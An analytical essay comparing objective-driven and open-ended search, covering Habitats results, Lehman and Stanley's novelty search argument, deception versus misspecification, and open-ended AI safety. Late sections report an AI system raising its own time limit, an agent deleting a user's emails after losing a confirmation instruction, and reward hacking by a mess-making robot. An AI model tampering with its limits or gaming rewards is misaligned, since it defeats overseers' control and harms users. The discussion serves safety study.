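Rescaling can make small differences look large. Suppose a population has two policies, which score 100 and 99 under one reward and 50 and 51 under another. After rescaling, their lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are as far apart as such scores can be, although the policies perform almost identically. The effect is usually weaker with more policies, but a Planner that aimed for a high diversity figure could still reach it with rewards that magnify trivial differences.

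Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats on the card table and three simulated movement tasks, with three runs of each. One comparison method removed the Planner and passed surviving rewards straight to the Mutator, and the other generated each new reward independently.

| Method | Diversity in the final population | Average diversity over all generations | Quality in the final population | Average quality over all generations |
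|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Without the Planner | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Independent rewards | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Habitats has a clear advantage in diversity but not in quality. "Quality" here is a policy's rescaled score on its own reward, so the best policy in the population at something worthless scores a perfect 1. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity figures aren't directly comparable either, because each method calculates them with its own generated rewards. The Planner could also choose how many new rewards to create, while the other methods created one for each survivor, so the total training could differ.

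Videos and descriptions of the behaviours are some evidence that the variety is real. In separate cases, a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards, crawl forwards and jump repeatedly. The choice of language model also made a large difference to diversity. On the card table, the strongest of three Gemini models gave a diversity score of 0.80, which was 62% and 110% higher than the scores with the other two. Quality was nearly perfect with all three.

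The most informative test used ten card tasks that the researchers had fixed before evolution began. For each method, they trained a controller to choose among 15 surviving policies, then compared it with an agent trained from scratch on the task for 20,000 episodes. After 10,000 episodes of training, the controller won 62% of comparisons with the Habitats policies, 53% with policies from the version without the Planner, and 47% with policies from independent rewards.

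This comparison doesn't depend on the rewards that each method invented, so it is better evidence of useful variety than the diversity scores. But the advantage is small. If each task counts once per run, there are 30 comparisons, and the difference between Habitats and the version without the Planner is only two or three of them. The 10,000 episodes also don't include the training that produced the 15 policies. That training is worthwhile only if someone will reuse the policies for many tasks.

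## Judging the case for abandoning objectives

Lehman and Stanley's case against objectives is mainly about guidance. Its central claim, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, is that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument looks like this:

| Step | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A search for a distant goal usually scores candidates by how close they seem to it | Guidance |
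| Premise | The stepping stones to a distant goal often do not resemble it | Guidance |
| Premise | The more ambitious the goal, the less the score reveals about the way there | Guidance |
| Conclusion | A search that follows the score will usually miss an ambitious goal | Deception |
| Premise | Evolution and human culture keep innovating without a single fixed goal | Innovation |
| Practical conclusion | Searching for novelty sometimes reaches a goal better than searching for the goal | Guidance |
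| Broad conclusion | The greatest discoveries may come only to people who stop specifying them in advance | Purpose |

The argument is based on the assumptions that the goal is worth reaching and that a solution at the goal would get the highest score, so none of these claims is about a bad metric.

The broad conclusion goes much further than the practical one. Lehman and Stanley suggest that a search can either pursue a specific goal that is not too ambitious, or discover many interesting things that nobody predicted or necessarily wanted. Someone who chooses discovery gives up both J as a guide and any advance definition of success, so they can only judge the results afterwards. That may suit an artist or a basic researcher, but it is little help to an engineer who needs a controller for a particular robot.

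### How well the premises hold up

The premise about stepping stones goes back to John Stuart Mill, who called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon must, or probably will, resemble the phenomenon itself. Lehman and Stanley give the example of humans, who look little like their flatworm ancestors. They also cite Picbreeder, the website where people evolve images. The close ancestors of a complex image there usually did not resemble it. Users chose the ancestor of a car because they liked it for some other reason. Users who set out to evolve a particular kind of image were often frustrated.

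Mill's point shows only that resemblance is not guaranteed, not that most ambitious goals lack a useful measure of progress. The Picbreeder images are also a selected sample, because people picked them after they had appeared. Nobody listed a set of goals in advance and counted how many had misleading scores.

FunSearch, the system that improved the bound on the cap set problem, counts against abandoning objectives. It pursued an ambitious mathematical goal by building on high-scoring programs. But people also guided the search, without changing its goal. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers noticed a symmetry in some of these programs, restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and quickly found much larger ones.

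Lehman and Stanley tested the premise about ambition on 360 random mazes, measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest route to the goal. They ran novelty search, search guided by distance to the goal, and random selection ten times each on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either alternative. But all three methods did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and none could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes with routes longer than 80.

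Random selection uses no score, so its decline shows that longer mazes are harder for reasons other than deception. If they are also more deceptive, novelty search's lead over distance-guided search should grow with the length of the route. The reported test does not establish this because it compares the intercepts of the lines fitted to the results, which indicate how far apart the lines are. A growing lead would appear as a difference in their slopes. The experiment is good evidence that novelty search beats distance-guided search in many kinds of maze, but weaker evidence that a more ambitious objective makes a score more deceptive.

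The examples from evolution and culture are harder to interpret. Lehman and Stanley point out that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single-celled ones, so selection for reproduction may not explain their complexity. They also argue that a single fixed goal would either be deceptive, and progress would stall, or be reachable, and innovation would stop once the process reached it. This is a good reason not to expect endless innovation from a fixed goal, but it doesn't count against using an objective when a designer wants only one solution.

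Lehman and Stanley also cite a theorem by Wolpert and Macready to show that no general cure for deception exists. Wolpert and Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so novelty search has no general advantage either.

### From "deceptive" to "deceptive and misaligned"

Dharna and colleagues add misspecification to the argument. They worry that automated systems overseeing other AI systems will each pursue a flawed proxy objective of their own or fall victim to the system they oversee. They say this difficulty echoes *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which they read as claiming that objectives for sufficiently challenging tasks are "inherently deceptive and misaligned". Drawing on the book's point about stepping stones, they also suggest that even a carefully specified objective may inhibit exploration.

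These are separate complaints. A system that games its overseer makes J less reliable for judging the result, while unrewarded stepping stones make it less reliable for guiding the search. A stand-in that more accurately captures what the designer wants would still reduce the specification gap, and one that better measures progress would still reduce the search gap. Dharna and colleagues themselves write that AI can accelerate scientific discovery when it works under well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human judgement.

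A hard task can also have an aligned objective. Suppose a mathematician has stated a difficult theorem correctly and has a reliable proof checker. Any proof that passes is what the mathematician wanted, even if the scores for partial proofs guide the search badly.

Lehman, who co-wrote the book, treats the two problems separately in his 2019 chapter. His example of a faulty fitness function is an office robot that earns fitness for each mess it cleans up and so learns to make new messes. He also notes that even when the objective is correct, the policies at its local optima might not be aligned with human values.

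A search failure can therefore do as much harm as a specification failure. Suppose an office robot's score correctly weighs cleanliness against breakages. The search might settle on a fast robot that sometimes knocks over a vase, because every small reduction in speed loses more in cleaning than it saves in breakages. A robot that moved in a completely different way might do better on both. Someone who saw the broken vase could fairly call the robot's behaviour misaligned, but rewriting the score would not fix the search that caused it.

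### The case for a single failure

There is still a serious argument for treating deception as a kind of misspecification. When a search uses a score to decide which candidates to build on, the designer intends the score as a proxy for how close each candidate is to the goal along a route the search can follow.

In landscape A, the deceptive row of nine states, J gives state 0 a score of 4 and state 6 a score of 0, even though state 0 is eight steps from the best solution and state 6 is only two. As a measure of progress, J ranks these states in the wrong order, just as a misspecified J can rank a flipped block above a stacked one. On this view, a search stuck in a dead end has found an exploit, because it scores well without making progress. If the designer instead scored each state by the number of steps remaining, the search would go straight to state 8.

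Lehman and Stanley's wording supports this view. They call a fitness function a heuristic and attribute deception to a fault in the objective function, not in the algorithm. They also describe novelty as a "proxy for stepping stones", so their method replaces one proxy for progress with another.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes metrics that people use so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". This description covers both failures. Further climbing is ineffective at state 0 in landscape A, and a stronger search is harmful in landscape C, where the highest score belongs to a worthless exploit.

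### Why the distinction still matters

The single-failure argument is right that J is a bad measure of progress in landscape A. But J also has to identify the best solution, and in landscape A it does that perfectly. A designer who called J simply misspecified would lose this information.

Whether J is a good measure of progress also depends on the search algorithm, because longer jumps remove the deception in landscape A while J stays the same. Deception is therefore a fault in the combination of objective and algorithm, whereas Lehman and Stanley suggest that the fault is in the objective alone.

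A search strong enough to escape local optima should find the wanted solution if J is deceptive, but an unwanted one if J is misspecified. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives an example of misspecification from autonomous driving. A model that imitates human drivers can improve its average score by predicting routine journeys more accurately, even if it responds less safely to rare hazards. Training it harder on the same score could make those responses even less safe.

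Someone who holds the single-failure view could reply that nobody can search thoroughly enough to test these predictions on an ambitious goal. That is probably true for the Picbreeder skull. But the two failures differ even without extra search. If the designer finds a solution by some other method, they can rely on a deceptive J to score it highly, whereas a misspecified J might score an exploit higher.

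The two failures therefore need different remedies. If J is deceptive, novelty, new moves and potential-based shaping can all improve the guidance while J remains the test of success. A misspecified J requires a change to the score, the environment or the success test. A designer who confuses the two failures might rewrite a sound test because a search got stuck, or widen the search on a misspecified J and find the exploit sooner.

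The single-failure view helps explain why the problems often occur together. When designers add a bad measure of progress to the reward, it can become a bad objective, as with the bicycle that circled its starting point.

More ambitious goals may also make both problems more likely. Lehman and Stanley write that a suitable objective function is harder to craft for a more complex task, and *Alignment via Generalization* similarly describes objectives becoming harder to specify and failures becoming harder to diagnose. If so, the two failures would tend to appear together while remaining distinct.

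A more modest version of Lehman and Stanley's argument also holds up. Even when people can describe a goal correctly and recognise it when they see it, a search that rewards resemblance to the goal can fail to reach it. In that case, it can help to keep intermediate results without knowing where they will lead.

A program by the physicist Mario Krenn worked this way. As he told Dharna and colleagues, it assembled simulated optics experiments at random and looked for complex forms of quantum entanglement. Whenever an arrangement produced a non-trivial entangled state, the program added the arrangement to a toolbox for later experiments. Krenn thought nine dimensions of entanglement was the limit with the resources he had allowed, but the program found an arrangement with ten. It needed a simulator that could calculate what each arrangement would produce, but not a score for how close each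 one came to that result.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that learn to cross them. POET periodically moves agents from one course to another, and some eventually solve courses that direct optimisation could not. Here too, the system drops the single fixed route to the goal but keeps a way to judge whether an agent can do the task.

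Critics of novelty search object that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where the designer wants the search to go, while novelty depends on where the search has already been. This is a good answer to the worry about deception, because a dead end is no longer novel once the search has explored it. But a novelty score can still reward useless differences, so the reply does not address misspecification.

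### Is open-ended search safer?

Some also argue that search without a fixed objective would be safer, because a powerful system would have no wrong objective to pursue. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes the fear behind this idea through a well-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligent machine whose sole objective is to make paperclips takes over all the planet's resources to make more of them.

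Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a search can depart from what people want. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to achieve, including safety, so it corresponds to the purpose behind U. The *explicit incentives* are what the search selects for. *Agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

In a directed search for a good classifier, the explicit incentive is usually accuracy, which is close to the ideal objective. In an open-ended search for intelligence, the explicit incentive might be survival and reproduction, in the hope that intelligence will emerge. Removing the objective J therefore leaves a gap between what people want and what the search selects for, and can even widen it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who has only indirect influence over what the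 economy produces.

Their main case study is human evolution, which partly supports both sides. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but people also pursue justice, creativity and love. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth depends on this freedom from evolution's incentives. This is perhaps the best reason to hope that an open-ended search could produce something better than its designers knew how to specify. But evolved desires can also lead to obesity and drug addiction, and an artificial agent could depart from its incentives in ways nobody wants. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that safety may be harder to achieve in open-ended search than in directed search because the incentives are indirect.

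Hughes and colleagues also expect open-ended systems to be difficult to control. By their definition, a system is open-ended for an observer if its outputs keep getting harder to predict from what the observer knows now, but become easier to predict as the observer studies more of them. They write that such systems often lack well-defined objectives that a designer could modify and are "increasingly unpredictable by design". They list specification gaming among the risks and say that directing such a system effectively without making it less open-ended is an open problem.

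However, their definition of an open-ended system does not require it to lack an objective. One of their examples is AlphaGo, whose objective was always to win. Its strategies kept surprising expert Go players, even though they could predict that it would play to win. Some open-ended systems therefore have a clear objective that designers can inspect and change, and others do not, so an argument about one kind may not apply to the other.

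Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety work must come before open-ended AI agents are deployed. A fixed reward makes behaviour somewhat predictable, because a trained agent is more likely to act in ways that earn a high reward. Without that stabilising objective, they argue, behaviour is harder to predict over long periods. Safety tests can also go out of date, because a system that passes today may later produce something unlike anything in the test. And designers can still encode their values wrongly in the process that decides what to keep.

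These are good reasons for caution, but they do not establish how dangerous open-ended systems are. Sheth and colleagues derive unpredictability from the definition of novelty, which concerns how well an observer can predict a product, not how much harm it does. A program that composed endlessly novel melodies could meet the definition and harm nobody. A fixed reward also provides less stability than the contrast with open-ended systems suggests. If the reward is misspecified, people may correctly predict a high J without foreseeing the behaviour that earns it.

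Some of the real-world examples fit the argument poorly. In one, an agent built on OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after the software that condensed its working memory discarded an instruction to ask first. The agent was still pursuing its task, so the accident shows the danger of losing a constraint rather than of having no objective.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They point to OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 entries while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures show that a fast-growing collection had security problems, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable.

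The paper also considers more optimistic views. Some researchers think groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not continue in a less restricted one. Others value open-ended methods because they expose weaknesses in AI systems. The search for exploits in NHL 26 showed this benefit, but people judged what that search found, so the benefit gives no reason to trust whatever an open-ended search produces.

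Attempts to steer natural processes have had mixed results. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders can produce tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and releasing cane toads in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the original problem. The foxes are an encouraging example of control, but their breeders had a definite objective and selected for it.

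Ecoffet and colleagues propose ways to measure control in artificial systems. Researchers could copy a search partway through, continue each copy with different random numbers, and see how far the results diverge. They could also use novelty search to find as many robot behaviours as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. This test would require a written rule against crashes, so researchers would have to specify part of U even though J no longer guided the search.

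A system can also work around a written limit. Dharna and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, which generates its own research ideas and runs experiments to test them. When one experiment exceeded a two-hour limit, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. Being able to choose its own research ideas did not stop it from tampering with the limit.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations because the evidence is inconclusive. None of these papers compares how often accidents happen in open-ended and directed search, so the claim that open-ended search is more dangerous remains uncertain, and the claim that it is safer has less support. Showing that written objectives can fail is not enough to justify abandoning them, because there must also be some reason to expect the alternative to produce results that people want.

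### Questions to ask about an argument against objectives

1. **What does the argument reject?** It may reject J as a guide, J as a success test, or the practice of deciding on a purpose in advance.
2. **Would the designer want the solution with the highest score?** If so, J can remain the success test even if it guides the search badly.
3. **What would a stronger search find?** An argument about deception should predict a better result, and an argument about misspecification should predict a worse one or no improvement.
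4. **How well did random selection do on the same problem?** If it failed too, the problem may be hard for reasons other than a misleading score.
5. **Did anyone choose the goals before the search began?** Discoveries that people select afterwards show that a search can find something interesting, not that it can find what someone needs.
6. **What does the alternative select for?** It helps to imagine the least useful result that would do well by that measure.
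7. **Who or what will recognise a good result?** If an exploit could pass the test, changing how the search explores will not solve the problem.
8. **If the claim is about safety, what could people change after a harmful result?** They also need evidence that the change would work, and a comparison with what they could do in a directed search.
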